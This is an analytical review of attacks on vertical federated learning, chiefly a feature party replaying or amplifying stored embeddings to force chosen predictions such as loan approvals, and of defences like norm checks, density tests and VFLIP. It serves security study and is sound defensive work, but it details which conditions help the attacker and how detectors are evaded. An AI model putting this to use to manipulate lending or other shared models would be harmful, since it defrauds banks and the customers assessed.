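The embedding swap also raises doubts about the baselines in the triggerless paper. Bai and colleagues report success rates of 100% on MNIST and 98.6% on CIFAR-10 for VILLAIN with four participants. When Liu and colleagues reran VILLAIN, they got 2% and 8%. In their runs, all four attacks inferred almost the same share of labels, about 55% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. They probably gave every attack the same labels from clustering, in which case VILLAIN would have run without the embedding swap, its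 best component. The two papers also used different models. The claim that the triggerless attack outperforms trigger-based ones "by 2 to 50 times" is therefore unreliable, although the triggerless attack's own success rates do not depend on the comparison.

### Does hiding the labels prevent the attack?

A label party might hope to stop substitution by making its labels harder to infer. Liu and colleagues tested two such defences. Marvell adds noise to the gradients that is optimised to hide the labels without spoiling the model. The confusional autoencoder trains the model on disguised labels, each spread over several classes so that the labels look alike. The table gives the success rate of the triggerless attack with four feature parties.

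| Dataset | No defence | Marvell | Confusional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 88.6% |

Marvell lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 14 points, and the autoencoder lowered it by at most 8. These effects are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 19 points. On Fashion-MNIST, success against true source-class samples rose from 81% to 88% under Marvell.

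Both defences are limited because the label party needs the bottom model to produce embeddings that help predict the labels, and the attacker wants those same embeddings. Enough noise to hide the classes would also ruin the model. When Bai and colleagues defended against VILLAIN, strong noise on the gradients reduced label inference but also made the model less accurate. Sending only the largest gradients did little, because those carry most of the information about the labels.

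The attacker can also get labels from outside the system. If a customer tells the company that the bank approved her loan, the company has a labelled example, and the triggerless attack needs only one for each class.

A month after the triggerless attack, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, questioned the assumption behind it. They argue that bottom models mostly extract features and that the top model is mainly responsible for mapping those features to labels. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the bottom models, and the gap widened as more parties joined.

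They also offer a proof that this information increases with every layer, but the proof looks wrong. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so within one party's bottom model, a layer cannot add information about the true label. The proof treats the true label as the output of the last layer, but the last layer outputs the prediction. Deeper layers may well make the class easier to extract, which would explain the measurements.

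In their main experiment, which doesn't rely on the proof, Liu and colleagues kept the same images but merged the classes so that they no longer matched the natural groups in the data. On MNIST, for instance, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy hardly changed, but label inference got worse relative to guessing. They conclude that attacks of this kind succeed mainly when the features fall into groups that match the labels.

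The reported drop comes partly from how they present the results. They rescale each accuracy to the level of chance in the original task, so a perfect attack on odd and even digits would score only 20%. The clustering attack's score of 17% is a raw accuracy of 85%, about the same as its accuracy on the ten digits. That accuracy is less impressive with two classes than with ten, but it is good enough for choosing a record to replay. But on photographs of house numbers, clustering did no better than guessing once they merged the classes.

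This matters for loans because investors may fall into groups by age or wealth that have little to do with whether they repay. The company could then learn much less from clustering than it does with images of digits. The experiments used only images, so they don't show how large this effect would be on financial records.

Based on their findings, Liu and colleagues propose a defence that moves the last layers of the bottom model into the top model. In two-party systems, moving three layers reduced the clustering attack's accuracy from 38% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 21% on the house numbers, but only from 95% to 86% on MNIST. A second attack, which fine-tunes the bottom model on a few labelled samples, was less affected and still reached 65% on the house numbers. The joint model stayed as accurate as before. However, embeddings from a shorter bottom model retain more of the raw features,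 which makes it easier for the label party to reconstruct the feature party's data.

They tested this defence against label inference, not substitution. It might weaken the triggerless attack, because an average of embeddings that are closer to raw features may not resemble any real member of the target class. It should weaken an exact replay less, because the attacker still sends one real customer's complete record, and the layers moved from the bottom model to the label party still process it.

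## Which conditions make substitution succeed or fail?

A feature party that knows which record to send can still fail, because the honest parties' evidence may outweigh its own. Experiments have measured this for three attacks, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Replay sends a stored embedding, the generation attack builds one from the model's confidence scores, and the triggerless attack sends an amplified average of many stored embeddings.

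### The importance of the attacker's data

Qiu and colleagues varied the attacker's feature share from 10% to 90% in two-party systems. In their basic setting, the attacker trained honestly and could see the confidence scores. The generation attack succeeded about 99% of the time on three two-class tasks (company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews) once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed more than half. On a facial-expression dataset, it reached 99% only when the attacker held 90%. The replay attack generally needed more than half of the features to be effective.

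One paper treats a party's share of the features as a measure of its importance, citing earlier work in which a party's contribution was proportional to the number of features it owned. The paper's Android test shows that this is only a rough guide, since replay succeeded 100% of the time from the permission statistics and 22% of the time from the text descriptions.

The linear model explains the difference. Suppose one company holds a single feature with a weight of 3, and another holds nine independent features with a weight of 0.3 each. All the features follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the company's sum *a* is then

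one feature: 3

nine features: √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9

About one customer in 740 has a record three standard deviations above average. Such a record gives a* = 9 for the first company and a* = 2.7 for the second. If the bank's records give an applicant b = −4, the first company can get the applicant approved but the second can't, even though the second holds nine times as many features.

When researchers divide one table's columns without regard to importance, a larger share usually carries more total weight, so feature share predicts an attack's success fairly well. Companies don't divide their data this way. A bank might buy two or three very informative variables from a supplier, which would then have a tiny feature share but a lot of influence.

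Low feature importance protects against replay much better than against the generation attack, which succeeded 100% of the time from both sides of the Android test. A generated embedding doesn't have to match any real app, so it can take values extreme enough to make up for a small weight. But the attackers in this test had also tampered with training, which may partly explain the 100% success rate, since the model could have learned to respond to their embeddings.

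An experiment by Liu and colleagues with the triggerless attack more cleanly separates the attacker's influence from its share of the features. They changed only the attacker's learning rate, which sets how far its bottom model moves at each training step. When the honest feature parties trained at a rate of 1, lowering the attacker's rate from 1 to 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 3% on MNIST and from 85% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10. The attacker held the same features throughout, but its bottom model learned less at the lower rate, so its embeddings gave the top model less information.

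Liu and colleagues expect feature parties in real systems to hold data of comparable importance, because participants want to balance costs and benefits. They concede that an attacker with the least significant features would do worse. Their expectation seems optimistic, since a bank with detailed repayment records may well buy data that help only with borderline cases. In those cases, however, even a weak feature party may have enough influence for substitution to succeed.

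### Complete attributes and half images

Qiu and colleagues found tables easier to attack than images, and they suspect the reason is how they divided the data. In the bankruptcy data, each party gets complete attributes, such as a financial ratio. But they cut each digit image down the middle, so the attacker may hold half of a loop that could belong to a 3 or an 8. They argue that a single attribute or word can determine a class, whereas classifying an image requires a complete recognisable object, such as a cat's ears.

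This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. The tables and texts all had two classes and the images had more, so the number of classes would explain the same pattern. The film reviews also count against it. Qiu and colleagues split each review by its proportion of words, which leaves the attacker with a fragment, much as cutting an image does. The generation attack still did about as well on the reviews as on the bankruptcy data.

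Complete features don't guarantee an easy attack either. In Pang and colleagues' NUS-WIDE test, both parties held complete features, yet none of the attacker's ordinary inputs dominated.

To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same task twice, once with whole attributes on each side and once with fragments. The question matters less for loans. A financial company would normally hold a customer's whole portfolio and the decision has two classes, so loans are among the easier targets under either explanation.

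### The number of classes and their similarity

In a two-class system, any substitution that changes the prediction produces the class the attacker wants. With ten classes, the target class has to score higher than nine others, and with a hundred it has to score higher than 99.

Qiu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, for attackers who saw the confidence scores and had tampered with training. On CIFAR-100, all the attacks performed worse when the feature share was below 70%. Some of this loss may come from weaker tampering, because the attackers tampered with 1% of the target class's training samples, which is 50 images on CIFAR-10 but only five on CIFAR-100.

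The attacker's choice of classes can matter more than their number. Qiu and colleagues tried every pair of source and target classes on CIFAR-10 with the generation attack and a feature share of 30%, but did not repeat this for the replay attack. The table gives some of the pairs in both directions.

| Pair | First class changed to second | Second class changed to first |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, deer | 87.2% | 50.8% |
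| Ship, automobile | 79.0% | 40.9% |
| Dog, cat | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Deer, truck | 43.4% | 6.3% |
| Airplane, ship | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Bird, airplane | 40.2% | 34.5% |
| Horse, automobile | 0.01% | 8.3% |

The full set of results supports the paper's conclusion that the attack works better between similar classes. The average success rate is 32% when both classes are animals or both are vehicles, and 11% when one is an animal and the other a vehicle. If a model separates horses and deer poorly, the honest half of a horse image produces a fairly high score for "deer", so the attacker has a smaller gap between the two scores to overcome.

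Similarity between classes can't fully explain the results, because similarity is symmetric and the success rates for turning horses into deer and deer into horses differ by 36 percentage points. Some classes are easier targets than others. Averaged over all source classes, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the target was "deer" and 11% when it was "horse". The attack also turned deer into trucks 43% of the time, although the two have no obvious resemblance. Backgrounds may sometimes account for apparent similarities between objects, since birds and airplanes are often both pictured against the sky.

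In their other CIFAR-10 experiments, Qiu and colleagues used one default pair, changing airplanes to automobiles. At a feature share of 30%, this pair had a success rate of 57%, the highest of any target for airplanes and the tenth highest of all 90 pairs, which averaged 21%. Their CIFAR-10 results for the generation attack therefore probably overstate what an attacker with an arbitrary goal could achieve. Whether this pair is also favourable for replay is unknown.

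Liu and colleagues report that their triggerless attack is largely independent of the source and target classes. However, they tested this on MNIST with only one feature party, whose embedding was the top model's entire input, so the source class could not have affected the result.

The direction of the change matters even in a loan decision, which has only two classes. The attacker in the example needs to turn rejections into approvals, and the success rate for turning approvals into rejections would be little evidence of how often that works.

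### More parties

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether additional parties make the attack harder. Qiu and colleagues found that their attacks became more successful as parties joined, on both the bankruptcy data and CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues found that the triggerless attack became less successful. The table gives their results, with the attacker's feature share calculated assuming the parties divided each image equally.

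| Feature parties (MNIST / CINIC-10) | Attacker's share (MNIST / CINIC-10) | Success on MNIST | Success on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 / 2 | 50% / 50% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| 4 / 4 | 25% / 25% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| 7 / 8 | 14% / 13% | 84.1% | 77.9% |
| 14 / 16 | 7% / 6% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| 28 / 32 | 4% / 3% | 70.8% | 54.3% |

The downward trend is clear on both datasets, but the exact figures are less certain. For four feature parties on CINIC-10, the paper reports 92% in this experiment, 89% in its main comparison and 72% in a later test of model design, with standard deviations between 9 and 16 points.

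The studies reached different results because they varied different conditions. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and gave each new party 10%, taken from the label party. The label party's share therefore fell from 90% with two parties to 10% with ten. Adding parties left the attacker's share unchanged but divided the other 90% among nine parties, none of which held more features than the attacker.

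Splitting the honest features among more parties makes no difference in a linear model, but it can in a neural network. If the label party holds 90% of an image, its bottom model can recognise a whole airplane. If nine parties hold a tenth each, they produce nine embeddings of fragments, which the top model has to combine. This probably makes the honest evidence less decisive and easier for the attacker to override. Qiu and colleagues make a simpler argument that when features are spread among more participants, the attacker gains influence relative to each of them.

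In Liu and colleagues' design, each added party reduced the attacker's share of the image, while the other parties' share grew from nothing to almost the whole image. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CINIC-10 images are 32, so in the last row of the table each party probably held a single column of pixels. A 71% success rate on MNIST is surprisingly high under these conditions, and the decline reflects the attacker's shrinking share more than the number of parties.

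A bank cannot decide from either result whether to add suppliers. If a new supplier brings new information that contradicts the substituted record, the honest total grows and the attack gets harder. If the new supplier only takes over features the bank used to hold itself, the attack may get easier.

### What amplification can and cannot compensate for

Liu and colleagues credit the amplification factor for the attack's persistence with many parties. In the linear condition for averaged embeddings, the factor η multiplies the stored embedding's score s*, which has to outweigh k − 1 honest parties with an average opposition of m:

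η × s* > (k − 1) × m

With s* = 1.5 and m = 1, the attacker needs a scaling factor above 2 against three honest parties, above 6 against nine, and above 18 against 27. An attacker in a large system therefore has to send a vector many times its normal length unless its own evidence is unusually strong.

When the attacker multiplies its vector by a large enough factor, the honest scores become negligible, and a linear top model predicts whichever class the attacker's vector favours on its own. Amplification can therefore overcome any amount of dilution, provided the vector favours the target class. Otherwise no factor helps, because amplification also increases the wrong class's lead over the target.

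This may be why success still fell as parties joined. A single column of pixels carries little information about a digit, so the average of the inferred target group may point towards the wrong class. Liu and colleagues did not measure which class their averages favoured, but the Android test of Qiu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Their scale attack, which amplifies the embedding of a random target-class sample, succeeded only 11% of the time from the text side, half as often as replay. Many descriptions of apps in the target class presumably carry little information about the class or even fit the other one better, so amplifying their embeddings does not help.

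The scale attack did better than replay on image tasks with several classes, but replay was more stable on two-class tasks, particularly on the advertising data. Qiu and colleagues suspect that in a two-class task the attacker has to find features on the right side of the decision boundary, and that scaling a sample doesn't do this by itself.

### The quality of the trained model

The triggerless attack generally succeeds more often when the joint model is better trained. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, Liu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with the number of passes through the training data, while the joint model's accuracy rose and then levelled off. A higher learning rate for all parties also tended to raise both the success rate and the accuracy. Neither batch size (the number of samples the parties process in each training step) nor embedding length had a consistent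 effect on the attack.

More training helps the attacker because it makes the attacker's average embedding of the target class more distinctive. The label party could weaken the attack by training less, but its predictions would also get worse.

Better training should also strengthen the honest parties' embeddings, so it need not help every kind of substitution. If longer training doubled all the weights in the linear model, a* and b would both double, and the same replays would succeed as before. The triggerless attack gains more because it depends on clusters, which are poor early in training. Neither study measured how replay changes with training length.

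Qiu and colleagues suggest that low accuracy also explains why their attacks did poorly on facial expressions, where the joint model classified only about 60% of the test images correctly. A model that often misclassifies genuine features may misclassify substituted ones too. But accuracy doesn't reliably predict attack success across datasets, since the triggerless attack succeeded 89% of the time on CINIC-10, where the joint model was only 57% accurate.

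The depth of the bottom models also matters. When Liu and colleagues added three layers to every feature party's bottom model, the attack's success rate rose from 85% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 92% on CINIC-10. Deeper bottom models extract more of the class information before the embedding leaves the party, which makes the embedding more useful to the attacker. This result lends some indirect support to moving layers from the bottom model into the top model, the defence that largely the same group proposed against label inference.

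### Tampering with training

An attacker can increase its influence further by interfering with training. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the attacker adds a fixed noise pattern to its embeddings for 1% of the target class's training samples. It starts halfway through training and changes no labels. Because the pattern appears only with the target class, the top model learns to associate the two and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings.

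On CIFAR-10, tampering raised the success rate of an attacker with half of the features from 30% to 47% for replay and from nearly 60% to over 90% for the generation attack. The generation attack probably gained more because it starts its search from the noise pattern. Tampering also helped attackers with few features. The paper's headline result, a success rate of nearly 90% on a two-class task with only 10% of the features, depends on it.

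The 47% comes from an attack that is not strictly replay. After tampering, the attacker also adds the noise pattern to the stored embedding before sending it, so the embedding no longer matches any real record. The same applies to the replay figures in the Android test. The 30% is the better estimate for an attacker who trained honestly and sends unaltered embeddings.

The noise pattern alone rarely changed a prediction. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held 30% of the features, adding the pattern to an honest embedding had almost no effect if the attacker had tampered with 1% of the target class, and succeeded just over 10% of the time if the attacker had tampered with 9%. On the advertising data and the film reviews, however, the pattern alone had a high success rate once the attacker held more than half of the features. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on these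 datasets are more sensitive to the feature values.

Liu and colleagues tested subtler interference, in which the attacker's embeddings contain no planted pattern. On CIFAR-10, when the honest parties used a low learning rate, an attacker who trained its bottom model at a rate a hundred times higher raised its attack success rate from 51% to 98%. Secretly adding one layer to the attacker's bottom model raised the success rate there from 85% to 99.7%. Both changes break the agreed protocol but otherwise look like an effort to contribute a better model. An attacker who makes them also gives up the main advantage of the triggerless attack, which is that the attacker trains honestly.

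### What the experiments leave out

All of these results come from public datasets that the researchers divided themselves. Qiu and colleagues trained the whole system in a local environment and designated one bottom model as the attacker's. Their bankruptcy data contain 95 attributes of 6,819 companies, all from the *Taiwan Economic Journal*. Attributes from a single source are likely to overlap, so the simulated parties hold some of the same information. A bank's data and an investment firm's would overlap less, which is why the bank buys the firm's data. It is hard to say whether less overlap makes real systems easier or harder to attack, because it affects both the weight of the attacker's features and how strongly the honest party's features counter them.

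How the data are prepared may also affect whether substitution succeeds. Qiu and colleagues balanced the classes in the bankruptcy, advertising and Android data by oversampling, which adds samples to the rarer class, before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies or close variants of one bankrupt company's record can therefore appear in both sets. Balancing also removes the bias towards the common class that a model would learn from real records, where bankruptcies are rare. That bias might help an attacker who wants a failing company to look healthy.

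The reported success rates count a prediction as changed when the target class gets the highest score, but a lender might require a much higher probability before approving a loan. The rates are also averages over ten prepared embeddings. A 30% success rate for replay could mean that each stored record works on 30% of the samples, or that three records almost always work and the other seven almost never do. In the second case, an attacker who could identify those three would succeed far more than 30% of the time.

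The newer experiments still differ from business practice. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study again used benchmark data with randomly divided features. Huang and colleagues' 2025 study comes closer to banking because it used one public dataset on bank marketing and another on credit-card fraud, but it also split the features artificially between two parties. Its attack relies on computed noise, so the study does not test substitution.

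When that attacker tampered with every sample, the joint model's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% on bank marketing data and from 98% to 49% on card fraud data. These results show that one party can ruin predictions on financial data, but not that it can choose them. Accuracy on a balanced two-class test drops to about 50% whether an attack makes the predictions random or pushes every sample into the same class, and only the second would be useful to a company that sells loan approvals.

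## Can the receiver recognise substituted features from their values?

For each applicant, the company sends the bank a short vector of numbers, called an embedding, which the bank can check for anything unusual. This value check takes little time and needs no access to the company's records. But the bank or the coordinator must be able to read the embeddings, which encryption may prevent.

Some value checks measure the length of the vector or its distance from the centre of a class. Others search for the same vector under a different ID, or test whether it fits the embeddings from the other parties. All of these checks have to run on live requests. Liu and colleagues tested their triggerless attack against a detector that monitors embeddings during training. The detector worked well against attacks that plant a trigger but was useless against the triggerless attack, because that attacker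 behaves honestly during training.

### What a single vector can reveal

In an exact replay, the company reuses a vector that the agreed bottom model produced from a real record. It sends v_a(w) for an earlier customer *w*, and later sends it again for the applicant *u*. Suppose the bank's test T uses only the company's embedding. T gives the same result both times because the vector is the same. If T rejects the replay, it also rejects the genuine embedding for *w*.

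A test T that rejects 5% of honest embeddings therefore also rejects 5% of replays when the attacker picks its records at random, which is no better than rejecting 5% of requests at random. This is true even if T is a large neural network. The test may reject even fewer replays if the attacker picks records that the model confidently assigned to the target class, since those records are probably typical of the class.

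The bank could instead monitor the distribution of embeddings across many applicants. Suppose half of the company's embeddings normally favour approval. If the company substitutes features for 10 applicants out of 10,000, that share rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.5 points. Monitoring could catch a company that substitutes on a large scale, but not one that sells a few approvals.

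### Length

Liu and colleagues designed a size check against their own attack, in which the attacker sends an amplified average of stored embeddings. Once training has stabilised, the label party records the largest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) among each feature party's embeddings. At prediction time, it flags and replaces any embedding whose norm exceeds its sender's maximum. The table gives the attack's success rate.

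| Dataset | Without the size check | With the size check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 36.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 62.8% |

The check targets amplification. The attacker has to amplify its vector to outweigh several honest parties, and this makes the vector longer. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on photographs to the greater variety of honest embeddings. Some of these are very long, which raises the maximum.

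Averaging probably contributes too. The average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. On CINIC-10, the attacker's averages mixed several classes because most of its inferred labels were wrong. If such an average is a quarter as long as the longest honest embedding, the attacker can triple it and stay under the limit.

The size check cannot detect exact replay of an embedding stored during the period in which the label party recorded the maximum size, because that embedding cannot exceed the maximum.

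The check has the advantage of raising few false alarms. If new applicants resemble the training sample, the chance that a given applicant's embedding exceeds the maximum of 50,000 earlier ones is about 1 in 50,000.

### Distance from the class centres

A vector of ordinary length can still lie where no honest embedding does. The simplest test measures its distance from the average embedding of a class. Kernel density estimation is more flexible because it adds up how close the vector *v* is to each of *n* stored embeddings v_i:

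density(v) = (1/nh) × Σ K(‖v − v_i‖ / h)

The function K is largest at distance zero and falls as distance grows, and *h* sets how quickly it falls. A low density suggests that the vector is abnormal.

An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct vectors, does a similar job. It reconstructs unfamiliar vectors less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. Chen, Zan and colleagues (2024), in *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning*, used an autoencoder to clean training data. Their label party groups the joined embeddings by true label and discards any sample whose error exceeds the threshold for its label.

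They tested this filter on P-GAN, their own attack, which adds computed noise to the attacker's training records. With noise in 20% of the records, the filter recovered about 60% of the lost F1 score (a measure of classification quality) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36% on CIFAR-100.

This method depends on true labels, which the bank doesn't have when a new applicant arrives. Chen and colleagues note that replacing data from one class with data from another is easy to detect in training, because the label party can see that the embedding and the label don't match. Using the predicted label instead would not expose a successful substitution at prediction time, because the predicted label would then be the target class. The company's embedding would fit that class, and the bank's own embedding would look out of place.

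An exact replay can look more normal than honest data. If the replayed vector is among the stored embeddings, the density sum includes a copy of it at distance zero, where K is largest, while a new customer's honest embedding has no such copy.

The average that the triggerless attacker starts from is easier to detect than a replayed record. Suppose an embedding has 16 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical embedding then lies about √16 = 4 from the class centre, and almost none lie within 1. A check with a minimum distance as well as a maximum would therefore flag a vector at the centre. A replayed record would usually pass, because it usually lies at an ordinary distance.

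### Repetition

The bank can also compare the embedding with those the company has sent before. Two people with identical embeddings almost certainly have identical records. The bank can check for repeats quickly by storing a short fingerprint of every embedding and looking up the fingerprint of each new one.

How suspicious a match is depends on the data. Two customers are unlikely to own the same twenty securities in the same amounts. But if the company supplies ten yes-or-no attributes, thousands of customers will share at most 1,024 different embeddings. Even with detailed portfolios, all customers who own no investments have the same record.

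The bank also needs an earlier copy of *w*'s embedding for the lookup. It has one if *w* was in the training data or applied before, but not if *w* is a customer of the company who never dealt with the bank. Retraining the model changes each record's embedding, so the bank then has to start a new collection.

A tiny change to the vector also prevents an exact match, which is why the triggerless attacker adds random noise. The bank could flag near matches instead, but honest customers with similar portfolios also have similar embeddings. Checking for repeats is still worthwhile because it takes little computation and catches the simplest form of the attack, in which the company sells the same excellent record repeatedly.

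### Fit with the other parties' embeddings

None of these checks uses what the bank knows about the applicant. A joint check does, by asking how likely the company's embedding v_a is for someone with the bank's embedding v_b. In general, with *y* as the label,

p(v_a | v_b) = Σ_y p(v_a | y, v_b) × p(y | v_b)

Now suppose that the two embeddings are independent given the label. Among customers who repay, for example, the bank's records then give no clue about the portfolio. The formula becomes

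p(v_a | v_b) = Σ_y p(v_a | y) × p(y | v_b)

The bank's embedding now affects the check only through p(y | v_b), the probability of each label given the bank's data, so the check can detect only disagreement about the label. If the applicant and *w* belong to the same class, the check cannot distinguish their records.

A small example shows how strong the disagreement has to be. There are two classes, "approve" (the target) and "reject". The company's embeddings also come in two kinds, and each kind is 50 times likelier under its own class than under the other. Let *q* be the probability of "approve" given the bank's data alone. Up to a common factor, the likelihoods of the two kinds are

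approve-type embedding: 50q + (1 − q)

reject-type embedding: q + 50(1 − q)

If q is 2%, these come to 1.98 and 49.02, so the reject-type embedding, which is the typical honest one for such an applicant, is about 25 times likelier than the substituted one. If q is 40%, they come to 20.6 and 30.4, and the ratio is only about 1.5.

Two more columns in the table give the probability of approval that an ideal joint model computes after the substitution, and the share of honest applicants with the same bank records whose own embedding is of the approve type. A check that flags this type would also flag those applicants.

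| Approval probability from the bank's data (q) | How much likelier the typical honest embedding is | Approval probability after substitution | Honest applicants also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.8 times | 51% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 7.6 times | 85% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 3.7 times | 93% | 21.2% |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 97% | 40.4% |

The joint check is best at detecting substitutions that barely succeed. At 2%, the substituted embedding is just strong enough to change the decision. Below that, the attack fails, and the attacker would need stronger evidence from the company's side. At 40%, the attack succeeds easily, and the check has almost no evidence of substitution. In this example, the ratio for a successful substitution can't exceed 25, half the strength of the embedding.

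Raising the approval threshold moves this limit. If the bank approves only above 90%, the substitution works only for applicants whom the bank's own data put at 15% or higher. This stops some attacks but makes the remaining ones harder to detect, because the typical honest embedding is then at most 5 times likelier than the substituted one.

A joint check also flags honest people whose records disagree. Of 1,000 honest applicants in the 2% row, about 39 have an approve-type embedding, and about half of those really belong to the "approve" class. The check cannot distinguish them from an applicant who paid the company for a favourable result.

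If the bank discarded the company's embedding whenever it indicated a different class from the bank's own data, every decision would follow the bank's data, so the bank would have no reason to pay for the embedding.

### When the parties' data overlap

The independence assumption is often too strict. If the parties' features overlap, v_b can predict more about v_a than the label does. Suppose both parties' embeddings reveal which of five equally common age groups a customer belongs to. A record chosen at random matches the applicant's age group one time in five, so the bank could catch up to 80% of such replays without using the label. But a company that knows its customers' ages could choose a matching record.

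Two halves of a photograph share much of their information, including lighting, background and the outline of one object. Joint checks may therefore perform better in experiments that split a single image or table than they would between a bank and an investment firm.

### Detectors that compare the parties

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a joint check for systems with several feature parties. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. After the joint model is trained, the label party trains the autoencoder on the embeddings from the last pass. The label party hides one party's embedding and has the autoencoder reconstruct it from either all the others or only one of them.

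At prediction time, the network estimates each party *i*'s embedding from every other party *j*'s embedding separately. The anomaly score is the distance between this estimate and the embedding v_i that party *i* sent:

s_(j→i) = ‖estimate of v_i from v_j − v_i‖

A score above the threshold set for party *i* counts as one vote against *i*. If an embedding receives more than N/2 votes, where N is the number of parties, the label party treats it as malicious and repairs the input before making the prediction.

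Cho and colleagues report that this reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks over five datasets, including one on bank marketing, from 84.4% to 7.6%. The method works because during training the attacker can plant its trigger only beside embeddings of the target class. Adding the trigger later to a sample from another class creates a combination that was missing from the training data.

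A replayed embedding of the target class creates a similar mismatch, so VFLIP might catch it when the other parties' data clearly indicate a different class. But the voting rule never flags anything in a two-party system, the most common kind, because an embedding needs two votes to be flagged and can receive at most one. With three or four parties, all the others have to vote against the attacker. Cho and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of the parties, which also excludes a two-party system with one attacker.

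Separate votes also fail to combine the parties' evidence. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each of three honest parties, using only its own data, gives the target class a probability of 25%. In the example where embeddings are 50 times more likely under their own class, each party alone finds the typical honest embedding only about 3 times more likely than the substituted one, so all three may abstain. If their data are independent given the label, their combined estimate for the target class is 3.6%, and the typical honest embedding becomes about 18 times more likely than the substituted one. Separate votes make more sense when another party might also be malicious and distort a combined estimate.

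VFedAD (Lai and colleagues, 2023) also looks for anomalies in the embeddings. Huang and colleagues describe it together with VFLIP and Chen and colleagues' filter, and say that detectors of this kind use techniques like masked autoencoders and contrastive learning. VFedAD probably uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching pairs similar representations and mismatched pairs different ones. If the pairs are embeddings from two parties, the mismatched pairs join one person's data to another's, as replay does, so such a detector would be a natural candidate for catching replay.

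### The test against VeFIT

All three detectors date from 2023 or 2024 and are designed to catch interference with training. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested them at prediction time against their own noise-based attack, VeFIT (Vertical Federated Inference Tampering), which keeps the altered embedding close to the original. The tests had two parties, and the attacker tampered with half of the requests. The table shows results averaged over four datasets. Huang and colleagues call Chen and colleagues' filter P-GAN, which is the name of an attack.

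| Detector | Flagged requests that were attacks | Attacks flagged | Unflagged requests that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFedAD | 55.3% | 30.1% | 54.7% |
| P-GAN filter | 49.0% | 26.3% | 52.3% |
| VFLIP | 53.3% | 31.3% | 53.4% |

Since half of the requests were attacks, a detector that flagged requests at random would score 50% in the first and last columns. The three detectors did only slightly better. They missed about 70% of the attacks, and their scores imply they also flagged roughly a fifth to a quarter of the honest requests.

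The exact figures are doubtful. VFLIP's published rule cannot flag anything with only two parties, so Huang and colleagues must have changed it. The P-GAN filter needs true labels, which are missing at prediction time, so they must have adapted that too. On two of the four datasets, fewer than half of the requests the filter flagged were attacks, and more than half of those it let through were honest. These results cannot both be true if exactly half of all requests were attacks.

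The results are also a poor guide to replay, because the two attacks change the embedding in different ways. VeFIT keeps the embedding close to the applicant's own, so it may fit the bank's data almost as well as before. Replay substitutes another person's embedding, which may fit the bank's data badly. Checking the embedding and the bank's data together could therefore work better against replay than against VeFIT. Checking the embedding alone should detect replay no better than chance.

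### Attackers who expect a detector

The experiments in *VTarbel* (2025) use a system that already has a detector. The detector checks the parties' combined embeddings against a separate standard for each predicted class and rejects the request if the result looks abnormal. Most of the experiments use two parties and an autoencoder as the detector.

This detector stopped or weakened some earlier attacks that were not designed to evade it. On clothing images, it cut the success rate of Qiu and colleagues' generation attack from 84% to zero, and of Pang and colleagues' dominating inputs from 98% to 16%. *VTarbel* attributes such failures to over-optimised inputs, which lie far outside the range of normal data. But on CIFAR-10, dominating inputs still succeeded up to 75% of the time with the detector running.

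An attack by He and colleagues did better than most earlier attacks. It sends a vector from the region where embeddings of the target class are most common, so it is closer to replay than to an optimised input. It succeeded 84% of the time in one CIFAR-10 test and 100% on film reviews, but only 17% on CINIC-10.

The attack in *VTarbel* is designed to evade the label party's detector. It succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time in six of eight tests and about 40% in the other two. These rates count every test sample that received the target label, including those that already belonged to the target class. Such samples made up half of the film reviews but no more than about 17% of the samples in the other tests. The attacker did not need to know what type of detector the label party used. A detector's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is therefore little evidence of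 how well it will work once attackers adapt.

### Has anyone tested a detector on exact replay?

Qiu and colleagues, who introduced the replay attack, tested two countermeasures, input transformation and dropout. Both are meant to weaken an attack, but neither identifies false embeddings.

One comparison in *VTarbel* comes close to a test. In a simplified version of the attack, the attacker first answers some requests honestly and notes which samples receive the target label. It then answers later requests with unoptimised data from those samples, which amounts to exact replay. With the autoencoder running, the attacker obtained the target label for 36% of all test samples on clothing images, 60% and 41% in two tests on CIFAR-10, and 73% on written questions. When it answered every request honestly, it obtained the label for between 9% and 16%.

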